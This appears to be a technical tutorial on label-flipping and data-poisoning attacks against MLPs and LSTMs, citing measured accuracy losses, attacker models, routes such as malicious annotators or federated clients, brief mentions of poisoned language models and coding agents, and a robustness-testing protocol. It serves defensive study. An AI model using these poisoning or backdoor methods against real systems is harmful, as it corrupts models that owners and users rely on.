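# Data poisoning and label flipping in multi-layer perceptrons and recurrent networks

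## How training data can be poisoned and what to assume about the attacker

Data poisoning is the corruption of a machine-learning model's training data to make the trained model err in ways the attacker wants. In the simplest form, label flipping, the attacker changes the labels of some examples but not their inputs, for instance by marking spam emails as "legitimate" in a spam filter's training set. Attackers can also add their own examples or alter the inputs of existing ones. Multi-layer perceptrons, which map a fixed-length input to an answer, and recurrent networks, which process sequences, learn by the same procedure, and it gives false labels the same weight as true ones.

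### How a network learns from labels

A classifier is a function with adjustable numbers, its parameters $w$, that turns an input $x$ into a probability for each class. A loss function scores each prediction against the label. The usual choice is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the labelled class. A probability of 0.9 costs about 0.1 and a probability of 0.01 costs about 4.6, so confident disagreement with a label is expensive. Over $n$ examples the training loss is the average:

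$$L(w) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p_{y_i}(x_i; w)$$

Gradient descent lowers this loss in small steps. At each step the training program computes the gradient $\nabla L$, which points in the direction where the loss rises fastest, and moves the parameters a little way in the opposite direction:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta \nabla L(w_t)$$

The learning rate $\eta$ sets the length of the step. Each step usually uses a small batch of examples instead of the whole set.

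The effect of a wrong label is easiest to see in softmax regression, a classifier with a single layer of weights, one row per class. *Approaching the Harm of Gradient Attacks While Only Flipping Labels* (El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi, 2025) gives its gradient. In a batch of $N$ examples, an example with input $x$ contributes $(p_j - T_j)\,x/N$ to the row for class $j$, where $p_j$ is the predicted probability of class $j$ and $T_j$ is 1 for the labelled class and 0 for every other. If an attacker flips the label from class $a$ to class $b$, only $T$ changes. With learning rate $\eta$, the next descent step then moves the weights for class $b$ towards $x$ by an extra $\eta x/N$, and the weights for class $a$ away from it by the same amount. The attacker chooses the direction of this change, but its size depends on the input, which label flipping cannot alter.

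A multi-layer perceptron (MLP) puts one or more hidden layers between the input and the output. With one hidden layer the computation is

$$h = \varphi(W_1 x + b_1), \qquad p = \mathrm{softmax}(W_2 h + b_2)$$

Here $\varphi$ is a nonlinear function such as the hyperbolic tangent, and softmax turns a list of scores into probabilities that sum to one. Backpropagation computes the gradient for every weight by applying the chain rule of calculus layer by layer from the output backwards. MLPs can be very small. Muñoz-González, Paudice and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization*, attacked a spam filter with one hidden layer of 10 neurons and 54 yes-or-no inputs, each recording whether a given word occurred in the email. With two outputs, the network had 572 parameters, and it was trained on 100 emails. A network with more parameters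 than examples has room to fit wrong labels as well as correct ones. Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning*, point out that deep networks can memorise poisoned examples without doing noticeably worse on clean inputs, which means general accuracy can stay high despite a hidden fault.

A recurrent network handles inputs of varying length, such as sentences or sensor readings. It takes one element $x_t$ at a time and carries a hidden state $h_t$ from each step to the next:

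$$h_t = \tanh(W x_t + U h_{t-1} + b)$$

The network uses the same weights $W$ and $U$ at every step. Training unrolls the sequence into a chain of steps and backpropagates through all of them. The gradient that links an early input to a late error is a product with one factor per step, and over a long sequence it tends to shrink towards zero or grow very large. Plain recurrent networks therefore have trouble learning connections between distant steps.

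The LSTM (long short-term memory) is a recurrent network built to ease this problem. Beside the hidden state it keeps a memory $c_t$, and three gates control what happens to it:

$$f_t = \sigma(W_f x_t + U_f h_{t-1} + b_f)$$
$$i_t = \sigma(W_i x_t + U_i h_{t-1} + b_i)$$
$$o_t = \sigma(W_o x_t + U_o h_{t-1} + b_o)$$
$$\tilde{c}_t = \tanh(W_c x_t + U_c h_{t-1} + b_c)$$
$$c_t = f_t \odot c_{t-1} + i_t \odot \tilde{c}_t$$
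$$h_t = o_t \odot \tanh(c_t)$$

The function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\odot$ multiplies two lists entry by entry. The forget gate $f_t$ sets how much of the old memory is kept, the input gate $i_t$ sets how much of the new candidate $\tilde{c}_t$ is added, and the output gate $o_t$ sets how much of the memory passes into the hidden state. If a forget gate stays at 0.99 for 100 steps, about 37% of the original memory remains, while at 0.9 almost none does. The weights inside the gates are learned from the training data, so poisoned data can change what an LSTM retains as well as what it predicts.

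Labels take more varied forms for sequences than for the fixed inputs of an MLP. A film review has one label for the whole text, and because a recurrent network shares its weights across steps, one false label feeds into the gradient at every step of that review. Other tasks have a label at each step. In forecasting, the target is a later value of the same series, so an attacker has no separate label to flip and has to tamper with the recorded data.

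### Poisoning and tampering after deployment

Poisoning attacks tamper with training data, while evasion attacks, the other large family, disguise inputs to a finished model. *Adversarial Label Flips Attack on Support Vector Machines* (Xiao, Xiao and Eckert, 2012) illustrates the difference with spam. A spammer who pads a message with unrelated words to get past the filter is using evasion. Poisoning happens earlier, when the spammer flags legitimate mail as spam while the defender is still gathering training data. The resulting filter may then block legitimate mail from everyone. Older papers call evasion attacks "exploratory" and poisoning attacks "causative".

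An evader has to disguise each new message, whereas poison stays in the model until someone retrains it on clean data. Protection against one also does not carry over to the other. *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (Lu, Kamath and Yu, 2022) tested a training method known to help against disguised inputs. The poison lowered a three-layer network's accuracy by 1.5 percentage points both with and without the method.

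In a backdoor attack, the attacker needs access during training to plant a response to some trigger, such as a pattern or a word, and again later to present the trigger and set off the response. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues, 2020) mainly divides the attacks it surveys into backdoors and attacks that touch only training.

### Where the field began

Zhao and colleagues credit the idea of poisoning to Barreno and co-authors, and the early studies dealt with simple anomaly detectors. The line of poisoning research that later reached neural networks began with the support vector machine (SVM), a classifier that separates two classes by a boundary with the widest possible margin. Only the training examples on or inside the margin, or on the wrong side of it, determine the boundary. In *Support Vector Machines Under Adversarial Label Noise*, which they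 call a preliminary study, Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2011) showed that an attacker who controls some of the training data can subvert an SVM, and they proposed a correction to make the classifier more robust.

A year later, Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012) also altered the training images themselves. In *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, they started with a mislabelled copy of a training image and changed its pixels step by step, each time in the direction that most increased the classifier's error. The classifier learned to tell two handwritten digits apart from 100 images in MNIST, a standard collection. In the runs they show, adding a single altered image raised the error from 2–5% to 15–20%. The starting point of each run, an ordinary random label flip, raised the error far less.

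In 2012, Xiao and colleagues studied how an attacker could best choose a limited number of labels to flip. They flipped 20 of 100 labels in an artificial data set. For an SVM that can draw curved boundaries, the error rose from 3.2% to 32.4% on one pattern and from 5.1% to 40.8% on another. Flipping 20 labels at random hardly changed the error. They concluded that defences designed for random label noise may rest on overly optimistic assumptions, since an attacker who chooses which labels to flip can do more damage.

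All of this relied on SVM training being a convex problem, which neural network training is not. The search for an SVM solution cannot get stuck in a poor local minimum, and an attacker can calculate how the solution shifts when one training point moves. In 2017, Muñoz-González and colleagues were the first to craft poisoning points directly against neural networks, by tracing the steps of gradient descent backwards.

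### Writing down the attacker

A measure of poisoning damage means little without a description of the attacker. Muñoz-González and colleagues describe an attacker by goal, knowledge and capability. They took this scheme from earlier security research and extended it to problems with more than two classes. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, uses similar categories in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning and adds the type of learning method and the stage of the life cycle.

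The 2017 scheme divides the attacker's goal into three parts. The first is the property the attacker violates: availability, if the system stops being useful; integrity, if malicious activity gets through while everything else works normally; or privacy. The second is whether the attack targets particular inputs or all of them. The third, which applies only with three or more classes, is whether the attacker wants any error or a specific one, such as handwritten 8s being read as 3s. Lu and colleagues use three simpler categories. An indiscriminate attack, also called an availability attack, aims to lower overall accuracy. A targeted attack aims to cause errors on chosen inputs, and a backdoor attack aims to cause errors on any input that contains the trigger.

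Researchers use the names for these attacks inconsistently. Muñoz-González and colleagues call their attack on the digit 8 an availability attack, although it is aimed at one class and most researchers would call it targeted. Some also use "targeted" for any attack meant to produce a specific wrong answer, whatever the input. Checking how an attack was scored is safer than relying on its label. Availability attacks are scored by the fall in clean accuracy, which is the accuracy on untampered test data. Targeted attacks and backdoors are scored by the attack success rate, which is the share of chosen or triggered inputs that produce the output the attacker wanted. These attacks may barely change clean accuracy, so a team that monitors only overall accuracy could miss them.

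In this scheme, an attacker with perfect knowledge knows the training data, the features, the learning algorithm and the trained parameters. An attacker with limited knowledge who lacks the training data collects similar data (surrogate data). If they lack the algorithm, or cannot work out an attack on it, they train a stand-in (a surrogate model), prepare the poison against that, and hope it also works on the target. Lu and colleagues define perfect knowledge as including the test data too. They call an attack "training-only" if the attacker knows the training data, the model and the training procedure but not the test set, and "training-data-only" if the attacker knows only the training data. The 2017 experiments that Muñoz-González and colleagues describe as perfect-knowledge therefore appear in Lu's paper as training-only.

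Defenses are usually tested against an attacker with perfect knowledge, with the aim of measuring the worst case. This is sound advice, but for networks the test only shows that at least a certain amount of damage is possible. Finding the most harmful poison is a bilevel problem, in which every candidate has to be scored by training a model on it, and nobody solves it exactly for networks. Lu and colleagues, for example, did more harm to a network on the full MNIST set than the earlier 2017 method could, with no more knowledge of the target. Perfect knowledge is also a strong assumption. Biggio and colleagues acknowledged in 2012 that it is generally unrealistic for an attacker to know the training data, but defended the assumption as a way to study the worst case, and added that an attacker could use a surrogate set drawn from the same source instead.

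Label flipping differs from other poisoning attacks in what the attacker can change. An attacker may be able to change labels, add examples, alter the inputs of existing examples, or do some combination of these. Zhao and colleagues similarly divide attacks into label modification, input modification (which leaves labels correct, so the poisoned examples look normal to a human checker) and data modification, which covers changes to both labels and inputs as well as invented examples. What an attacker can change is independent of what the attacker knows. El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi, for example, study an attacker who can read the model's parameters at every round of training but can only flip a limited number of labels.

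Researchers disagree about which powers an attacker realistically has, and the answer depends on how the labels reach the training set. Lu and colleagues prefer to study added points, because changing the existing training data would require breaking into the defender's database. Muñoz-González and colleagues say that the attacker does not typically control the labels. Both positions make sense for data scraped from the web, but much less sense where outsiders do the labelling, since an annotator can alter labels without breaking into anything.

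A complete description of the attacker might be as follows for a malware scanner that learns from its users' corrections. The attacker wants one family of malicious files to pass as harmless. They know which features the scanner uses and can collect similar files, but have not seen the training set. They can submit up to 2% of a month's corrections and choose the label on each file, but cannot change the rest. Each of these details helps determine which experiments are relevant.

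### Routes to the labels

The scanner is modelled on PDFRate, an online service that checks PDF files for malware and lets users confirm or reject its verdicts. Muñoz-González and colleagues warn that a malicious user could gradually poison the system by sending wrong feedback. Malware labels are unreliable even without an attacker, because researchers gather samples through honeypots (machines left vulnerable on purpose) and from online services such as VirusTotal, where labelling errors are common. In 2012, Biggio and colleagues had already identified honeypots and web repositories as places where an attacker who cannot access an existing database can still supply new training data.

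The clearest case of a pure label attack involves paid annotators, who receive a fixed set of images and a fixed list of permitted labels. El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi cite this situation as a reason to study attackers who can change only the labels. Xiao and colleagues simulate a careless annotator, who mislabels examples that are hard to tell apart, and a malicious one, who mislabels easy examples. The SVM's performance was mostly unaffected by the careless annotator's errors but dropped with the malicious one's.

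In federated learning, many devices train a shared model on their own data and send only their updates to a central server. Goldblum and colleagues note that each participant has complete control over the data and labels on their device and over the update they send. But each participant sees only a small part of the overall data. Some systems also encrypt each update for privacy, which prevents the server from screening it.

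An attacker can sometimes poison training data without false labels. Goldblum and colleagues describe an attack on SpamBayes, an email filter, in which the attacker sends spam containing many words from ordinary correspondence. After training on these messages, the filter gives legitimate mail a higher spam score. Checking the labels would not reveal the attack, because the defender has correctly labeled the messages as spam.

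The way many organisations now produce labels gives attackers two more routes. If another model supplies the labels, an attacker can disguise an input so that the model mislabels it, and the input then enters the new training set with a false label. An employee or contractor with write access to the data also already has the powers that Lu and colleagues excluded because they would require a break-in. Both routes increase the number of people who could carry out known kinds of attack. Purchased data does too, and Zhao and colleagues list third-party data vendors among the points of entry.

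Recent reports give some idea of what happens outside the laboratory, though for different systems. AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026) covers a Reddit forum, with 46,000 followers, devoted to feeding false text to language models. Such groups once got the search engine DuckDuckGo's AI summary to state that Donald Trump had died of rabies. This may not strictly be data poisoning, since a search summary can draw on pages fetched at query time. TechNews' *AI 投毒成本低到嚇人* (2026) reports that the security lecturer Katie Paxton-Fear poisoned an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download, in an hour for less than $100. *Trained to betray* (2026), by Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues at Microsoft, discusses how poisoned datasets and poisoned copies of saved models can lead coding agents to run an attacker's commands. These examples, one prank and two demonstrations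 by security researchers, show that such attacks are possible and cheap. They don't provide a rate from which the owner of an MLP or an LSTM could estimate the chance of an attack.

### Counting the poison

The usual measure of an attack's size is the poisoning fraction, the number of corrupted examples divided by the size of the training set. This is ambiguous when an attack adds examples, because the training set can be counted before or after they are added. In the largest attack on their spam filter, Muñoz-González and colleagues added 20 points to a clean set of 100. Those points equal 20% of the clean set but make up 16.7% of the resulting 120 examples. Xiao and colleagues also poisoned 20%, but they did so by altering 20 of 100 labels, so the set stayed at 100 and only 80 correct labels were left.

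| Attack | Size of set afterwards | Poison as share of final set | Poison relative to clean set | Correct examples left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 mislabelled points added to 100 | 120 | 16.7% | 20% | 100 |
| 20 labels altered among 100 | 100 | 20% | 20% | 80 |
| 1,800 mislabelled points added to 60,000 | 61,800 | 2.9% | 3% | 60,000 |
| 1,800 labels altered among 60,000 | 60,000 | 3% | 3% | 58,200 |

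Changing a label adds a false example to the training set and removes a true one, whereas inserting a new poisoned point only adds a false one.

Lu and colleagues report the amount of poison as a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the clean set, so its share of the final set is $\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$, and an attack at 100% leaves half the data clean. Their "label flip" also adds data. They copy training examples, give the copies wrong labels and keep the correctly labelled originals. A reader who thought 100% meant that every label was wrong would greatly overestimate how much poisoning the network withstood. Muñoz-González and colleagues seem to use a fraction of the final set, since they describe 60 points added to 1,000 as less than 6%. The two conventions nearly agree at small fractions, but the absolute number of poisoned points can still be unclear. Lu and colleagues' standard attack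 on MNIST uses 3%, which is 1,800 points if the base is the full 60,000 training images and 1,260 if it is the 42,000 that remain after the attacker sets some aside for validation.

The size of the training set can affect an attack even when the poisoned fraction stays the same. Lu and colleagues held the fraction at 3% and enlarged the set, and both the 2012 attack on SVMs and the 2017 attack on networks became less effective. Xiao and colleagues found that for SVMs with curved boundaries, the percentage of flips needed to reduce the classifier to guessing rose with the size of the set. For SVMs with straight boundaries, it stayed roughly constant. So percentages from experiments on 100 or 200 examples probably overstate the danger to a set of 60,000. Large language models may behave differently. Anand (2026) writes in *The hidden cost of data poisoning in machine learning* that fewer than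 300 poisoned files will mislead one, but this count can't be converted to a fraction without the size of the training set.

El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi split the corrupted share of the examples into two factors, $\rho = kb$. Write access $k$ is the share of examples whose labels the attacker could change, and $b$ is the share of those that they do change. An attacker who can change 10% of the labels and flips half of those corrupts 5% of the set, as does one who can change half and flips a tenth of those. The second can do more damage because they have five times as many examples from which to pick the most harmful. These limits apply to each round of training, and the attacker may choose different examples each time, so more than 5% of the examples can be mislabeled at least once during training. The owner can't know $b$ in advance but can often find $k$ from records. If one annotator's account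 supplied 8% of the labels, whoever takes over that account can alter at most that 8%.

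## Measuring what random label flips do to a network

Flipping labels at random is the weakest kind of label attack and the easiest to simulate, so researchers use it as a baseline for attacks that choose which labels to flip or that craft training points. The damage depends heavily on how long training runs. In *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks*, Baygorrea and Gomes (2026) made 40% of an MLP's training labels wrong. The network classified 96.5% of clean test images correctly after about five passes through the data, and 65.9% after 200.

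### The pull of one wrong label

In softmax regression, the gradient for each class contains the factor $p_j - T_j$, the prediction minus the label. This factor is also the gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the class's score in any MLP or recurrent classifier that ends in softmax.

Suppose a two-class network gives an example's true class a probability of 0.99. The gradient on that class's score is −0.01 if the label is correct, so the example barely changes the network, but +0.99 if the label is flipped. One flipped example therefore pushes the score down as hard as 99 correct examples at the same confidence push it up.

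A flipped label pulls less on the network as the network's confidence $p$ in the right class falls. Take a group of inputs that the network cannot tell apart, and let a share $\rho$ of them carry flipped labels. The pulls from the clean and flipped labels cancel when $(1-\rho)(1-p) = \rho p$, which gives $p = 1-\rho$. With 20% of the labels flipped, the network settles at a confidence of 0.8 and still picks the right class, so its accuracy does not fall.

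Wrong labels also do little at the start of training. A ten-class network begins by giving every class a probability of roughly 0.1. If 40% of the labels are wrong and the errors fall evenly on the other nine classes, the average gradient is $0.1 - 0.6 = -0.5$ on the true class's score and about $+0.06$ on each false class's score. The average step therefore still raises the true class's score and lowers the rest, though it is only a little over half as large as it would be on clean data. Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, similarly explain the tolerance they observed by noting that the gradients from random labels roughly cancel within a batch, while those from correct labels add up. In their tests on MNIST, larger batches made a small convolutional network (an image network that applies the same small filters across the whole picture)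 more tolerant of wrong labels.

Once the network has learned the correctly labelled examples, their gradients shrink towards zero, and most of the remaining gradient comes from the flipped examples. The rest of training depends on whether the network can distinguish the flipped examples from their neighbours.

### What an ideal classifier would lose

An ideal classifier knows how often each label occurs for each kind of input and always picks the most common one. Let $\pi_k(x)$ be the true probability that input $x$ belongs to class $k$, out of $K$ classes. If each label is flipped with probability $\rho$, and the new label is equally likely to be any of the other classes, the label frequencies become

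$$\tilde{\pi}_k(x) = (1-\rho)\,\pi_k(x) + \frac{\rho}{K-1}\bigl(1-\pi_k(x)\bigr) = \frac{\rho}{K-1} + \Bigl(1-\frac{K\rho}{K-1}\Bigr)\pi_k(x)$$

Each label's new frequency is its old one multiplied by a constant, plus another constant. As long as the multiplier is positive, the most common label stays the most common, and the ideal classifier makes the same decisions. The multiplier reaches zero at a flip rate of $\rho = (K-1)/K$, which is 50% for two classes and 90% for ten. At a flip rate of 60%, an image that is certainly a 3 still has the label 3 in 40% of cases and each other digit in fewer than 7%.

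Above the threshold, the multiplier is negative and the true class becomes the rarest label. When Baygorrea and Gomes replaced every MNIST label with a wrong one, their MLP learned which class each image was not, and it got 0.5% of test images right, far below the 10% expected from guessing.

The flip rate can overstate the share of wrong labels, because some experimenters draw the new label from all $K$ classes, including the true one. With ten classes, only 90% of "completely random" labels are then wrong.

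Uneven flips are a different matter. Suppose an attacker relabels 30% of malicious files as harmless and leaves the harmless files alone. If files of a certain kind are malicious with probability $m$, only $0.7m$ of them now carry that label. The ideal classifier calls them malicious when $0.7m > 0.5$, so the threshold on the true probability moves from 0.5 to about 0.71. In general, if the attacker flips harmless labels at rate $\alpha$ and malicious ones at rate $\beta$, with $\alpha+\beta<1$, the threshold becomes

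$$m > \frac{\tfrac{1}{2}-\alpha}{1-\alpha-\beta}$$

With $\beta$ at 50% and $\alpha$ at zero, the threshold is 1 and nothing counts as malicious any more.

The number of errors this causes depends on how many files lie between the old threshold and the new one. If the features separate the classes sharply, almost none do. If $m$ is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the error of the ideal classifier rises from 25% to 29.6%. In the worst case, every file sits just below 0.71 and the error is 2.5 times the lowest achievable. *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise* (Priebe, Huang and colleagues, 2022) quotes a 1992 formula that agrees with this, in which the error grows by a factor of $1 + 2|\alpha-\beta|/(1-2\max(\alpha,\beta))$.

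Priebe and colleagues prove that a neural network can reach the ideal without any defence when labels are flipped uniformly at any rate below $(K-1)/K$. The proof requires the network's outputs to converge on the true frequencies of the labels, including the flipped ones, as the training set grows without limit. Some families of MLPs meet this condition if their size and training follow certain rules. In the paper's experiments, convolutional networks lost accuracy only slowly until the flip rate approached the threshold. Priebe and colleagues conclude that uniform flips need no mitigation, but this is much too optimistic for a network trained on a fixed data set until the loss stops falling.

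### Why a trained network falls short of the ideal

The ideal classifier predicts the majority label when the same kind of input is labeled many times. But a real training set usually contains each input once, with one label, so a large enough network can minimize its training loss by reproducing every label, including the false ones.

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) replaced all the training labels of CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, with random ones. An MLP with three hidden layers of 512 units fitted all the random labels but classified only 10.48% of the test images correctly, no better than guessing. The same network reached 52.39% test accuracy when trained on the true labels. Weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, did not stop the MLPs from fitting random labels perfectly.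 When only some of the labels were random, the networks fitted those too, and the test error rose steadily as the share of random labels grew.

*A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks* (2017), whose experiments included two-layer MLPs on MNIST, found that networks learn simple patterns shared by many examples before they memorise. Baygorrea and Gomes tracked this process epoch by epoch (an epoch is one pass through the training data). Their MLP had two hidden layers of 512 units and 669,706 parameters, and they trained it on 60,000 MNIST images for 200 epochs, with ten random seeds at each flip rate. After five epochs at a flip rate of 20%, the network gave the true class for 96% of the mislabelled training images. At a flip rate of 80%, it still did so for 83% of them. Accuracy on the test set peaked between epochs 3 and 6. The network began to reproduce the false labels around epoch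 10 to 12, had learned half of them by about epoch 20, and had learned 96–98% of them by the end of training.

| Labels flipped | Test accuracy at best epoch | Test accuracy at epoch 200 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 98.6% | 98.5% |
| 20% | 97.3% | 85.5% |
| 40% | 96.5% | 65.9% |
| 60% | 94.8% | 43.0% |
| 80% | 86.3% | 20.0% |

The middle column stays fairly close to the ideal. The right-hand column stays close to the share of labels that were correct (80%, 60%, 40% and 20%). A classifier that copied the label of the most similar training image would score about the same, because that label is wrong with probability $\rho$. The share of correct labels is therefore a reasonable first guess at the accuracy of a network trained to the end on an easy task with uniform flips.

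Rolnick and colleagues' results seem to contradict this, but they added false labels while keeping all the true ones. With 100 randomly labelled images added to MNIST for every correctly labelled one, a four-layer convolutional network still reached 91% accuracy. A perceptron with no hidden layer fell to 40%, and MLPs with one, two or four hidden layers lost accuracy more slowly than the perceptron. Because random labels are right one time in ten, about 89% of the final labels were wrong, just under the threshold of 90%. Most of the added examples were repeats of the same images with different labels, which no network could reproduce in full. This repetition cannot fully explain the results, since a check with fresh images gave nearly the same ones.

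The amount of correct data probably accounts for much of the difference. A convolutional network needed about 2,000 correct labels to reach 90% accuracy when there were 10 random labels per correct one, and about 10,000 when there were 50. Rolnick and colleagues argue that losing correct examples harms a network more than gaining false ones, which would make altering existing labels more harmful than adding false ones. They also stress that their noise was random, not adversarial.

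Networks tolerate fewer false labels in two-class problems, since every false label goes to the one other class. *An Effective Label Noise Model for DNN Text Classification* (2019) reports results on SST-2, which contains film-review sentences labelled positive or negative. An undefended classifier scored 87.3% on clean data, 79.1% with 20% of the labels flipped, 64.0% with 40% and 49.7% with 50%. Accuracy reached chance at 50% flipped, where theory predicts the collapse, but it had already dropped at the lower flip rates.

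### Recurrent networks memorise too

Garg, Ramakrishnan and Thumbe (2021), in *Towards Robustness to Label Noise in Text Classification via Noise Modeling*, ran a similar test on text. They compared a convolutional network with a two-layer LSTM that reads each sentence in both directions. Both networks were trained on TREC, which has 4,949 training questions in six classes, and on AG-News, which has 112,000 training articles in four. They flipped 10–50% of the labels in the training and validation sets and left the test set clean. They reported each network's test accuracy at the epoch with the best validation accuracy and at the last epoch, which was the 100th for TREC and the 30th for AG-News.

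| Network and data | No flips | 20% flipped, best epoch | 20% flipped, last epoch | 40% flipped, best epoch | 40% flipped, last epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, TREC | 93.8% | 89.4% | 79.8% | 79.6% | 54.8% |
| Convolutional, TREC | 92.6% | 89.2% | 87.4% | 82.2% | 67.2% |
| LSTM, AG-News | 92.5% | 91.3% | 89.8% | 89.3% | 85.6% |
| Convolutional, AG-News | 91.5% | 90.6% | 84.4% | 89.2% | 71.3% |

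On TREC, the LSTM's accuracy fell 24.8 points between its best and last epochs at a flip rate of 40%. (Garg and colleagues' text gives the rate as 30%, but their table lists it as 40%.) The LSTM memorised more than the convolutional network on the small data set and far less on the large one, so architecture alone does not determine how vulnerable a model is. Even at the best epoch, flipping 40% of the labels lowered accuracy on TREC by 14 points, compared with about two for the MNIST network. With fewer than 5,000 questions, the LSTM had much less correct data to learn from before it began memorising.

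Some recurrent networks may have too little capacity to memorise much. *Path classification by stochastic linear recurrent neural networks* (2021) found no marked drop in performance on artificial data when 15% of the training labels were wrong. That network has no gates and its recurrence is linear, so the result may not apply to an LSTM.

### Stopping before the network memorises

Early stopping means keeping the network from the epoch where it does best on held-out validation data. The obvious worry is that the validation labels may be partly false as well. For uniform flips this matters surprisingly little. If the true accuracy is $A$, the expected accuracy against the flipped validation labels is

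$$\tilde{A} = \frac{\rho}{K-1} + \Bigl(1-\frac{K\rho}{K-1}\Bigr)A$$

The multiplier is the same as before, so the epoch with the highest true accuracy is also expected to score highest against the false labels. But the differences between epochs shrink. With ten classes and 80% flips, the multiplier is 0.11, so a nine-point difference in true accuracy becomes about one point, which makes small validation sets unreliable.

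Measurements by Baygorrea and Gomes support this. With 5,000 falsely labelled validation images, early stopping lost at most 0.8 points compared with the best epoch at any flip rate up to 80%. With 500 images, it lost at most 0.5 points at rates up to 60%, but 3.8 points at 80%. They also tested Label Wave, which needs no validation data. It stops training when the number of training predictions that change from one epoch to the next first reaches a minimum. In its best setting, it lost at most about one point under flips. Stopping when the training loss levelled off was nearly as bad as training to the end, and lost 12 points at 20% flips and 65 at 80%.

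None of this protects against one-sided flips, which move the decision threshold even for an ideal classifier. If the validation labels have the same bias, the biased network will score higher on them than an unbiased one.

### Comparisons between kinds of model

In *Robustness of Selected Learning Models under Label-Flipping Attack*, Bhargava and Stamp (2025) compared ten kinds of model on 8,054 samples from seven families of Windows malware. They flipped 10% to 100% of the labels in each family, in steps of 10%. The MLP was the most robust. It started at about 98% accuracy, within one point of the best model, and stayed slightly ahead of a support vector machine (SVM) at every flip rate. The SVM lost almost no accuracy until more than 60% of the labels were flipped, dipped at 70% and then collapsed. A random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees, was among the most accurate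 models on clean data, but its accuracy fell almost linearly from the start.

Bhargava and Stamp say in their introduction that they flipped labels in the test set, but in their abstract and description of the experiment they say they flipped training labels. The results support training labels. If 60% of the test labels were wrong, even a perfect model would appear to score about 40%, so the accuracy curves of the SVM and the MLP could not have stayed flat. With seven classes, the threshold for an ideal classifier is 86% of labels flipped, and these two models came fairly close to it.

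Their ranking has two weaknesses. The convolutional network was fragile, but it received the malware as images, while the MLP received weighted counts of processor instructions, so the two differed in more than architecture. The data are also very unbalanced. One malware family supplies 54% of the samples and the four smallest together supply 3%, so a model that never recognised any of those four could still reach 97% accuracy.

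*An Empirical Analysis of Federated Learning Models Subject to Label-Flipping Adversarial Attack* (Bhatnagar, Chattanathan and colleagues, 2024) offers the most direct comparison of an MLP with an LSTM. The researchers trained seven kinds of model on MNIST by federated learning, dividing the images among 10 or 100 clients. A server averaged the clients' networks after each of ten rounds. The researchers varied the share of malicious clients from 10% to 100% and, separately, the share of labels that each of those clients flipped.

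| Model | Clean test accuracy, 10 clients | Clean test accuracy, 100 clients |
|---|---|---|
| MLP | 97.0% | 94.0% |
| LSTM | 98.1% | 95.0% |
| Convolutional network | 98.9% | 94.2% |
| Random forest | 84.3% | 70.9% |

The LSTM responded to the attack more like the MLP than like any other model, which Bhatnagar and colleagues found somewhat surprising because the two differ so much. The gradient argument makes the similarity less surprising, since a false label gives both networks the same error signal. The MLP's accuracy dropped steeply as the attack grew with 10 clients, and more smoothly with 100. But MNIST images are not natural sequences, so the LSTM result is weak evidence about LSTMs that process text or sensor data.

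How the flips were distributed across clients also mattered. At the same overall share of wrong labels, many clients with a few flips each harmed the MLP more than a few clients with many flips, while the reverse was true for a softmax regression. In ordinary training on pooled data, the two cases would be identical. Bhatnagar and colleagues built outlier rejection into their server, which may explain the MLP's result because it would catch a few badly corrupted clients more easily than many mildly corrupted ones. However, they do not make clear whether it was active during the attacks, and it would not explain the opposite result for softmax regression.

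Newer comparisons contradict the malware ranking. *Robustness Analysis of Machine Learning Models for IoT Intrusion Detection* (2026) tested models that detect attacks on internet-connected devices. Label flips lowered accuracy by up to 40%. The deep neural network and logistic regression lost the most, while the random forest was steadier. In *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026), a random forest lost at most 0.75 points on MNIST with up to 20% of the labels flipped, while logistic regression lost 7 points at 20%.

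These studies differ in their data, features and training settings, any of which could reverse a ranking. The MNIST and TREC results suggest that training time and the amount of correct data matter more than the choice between an MLP and an LSTM. Choosing an architecture for its supposed resistance to flips would be a mistake without testing it on the data it will use.

### Testing one's own network

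Such a test needs no special tools, only repeated training.

1. Set aside a test set whose labels a person has checked, and never flip any of them. Train on the unaltered data for a baseline. In *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods* (2025), MLPs trained with 20% uniform flips scored 99.2% on one table of data and 76.6% on another, a gap that may owe as much to the difficulty of the tasks as to the flips.

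2. Choose the flip rates. Rates of 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 40% cover most plausible cases. Add the share of labels that the largest single annotator or data supplier could change. Flip an exact number of labels, and always to a different class.

3. Run two patterns of flips. In one, spread the false labels evenly over the other classes. In the other, flip only the class that an attacker would most like to hide, and only to the class they would like it to pass for. Record the one-sided rate as a share of that class as well as of the whole set, since 1% of all labels can be a third of a rare class.

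4. Repeat each setting with about ten random seeds and report the mean and standard deviation. *Robust and Efficient Noisy-Label Time-Series Classification via Dynamic Time Warping* (2026) used ten separately corrupted training sets for each data set. Use one seed for the flips and another for the network's starting weights, so that a few extra runs can show which of them causes the variation.

5. Save the network after every epoch and report two results: one from the epoch that does best on validation data with the same pattern of flips, and one from the last epoch.

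6. Report the error for each class, and which wrong class the network chose. In *Poisoned Acoustics* (2026), 48 flipped labels, 0.5% of the training set, made a vehicle classifier call 95.7% of trucks cars. Overall accuracy stayed at 87.6%. Trucks were only about 3% of the data, and overall accuracy can never fall by more than the share of the class under attack.

7. For a recurrent network with a label at every step, vary the flip rate over time as well. *Learning under Temporal Label Noise* (2024) did this with gated recurrent units, a simpler relative of the LSTM, on four healthcare data sets. It used five patterns of time-varying error and one constant pattern for comparison.

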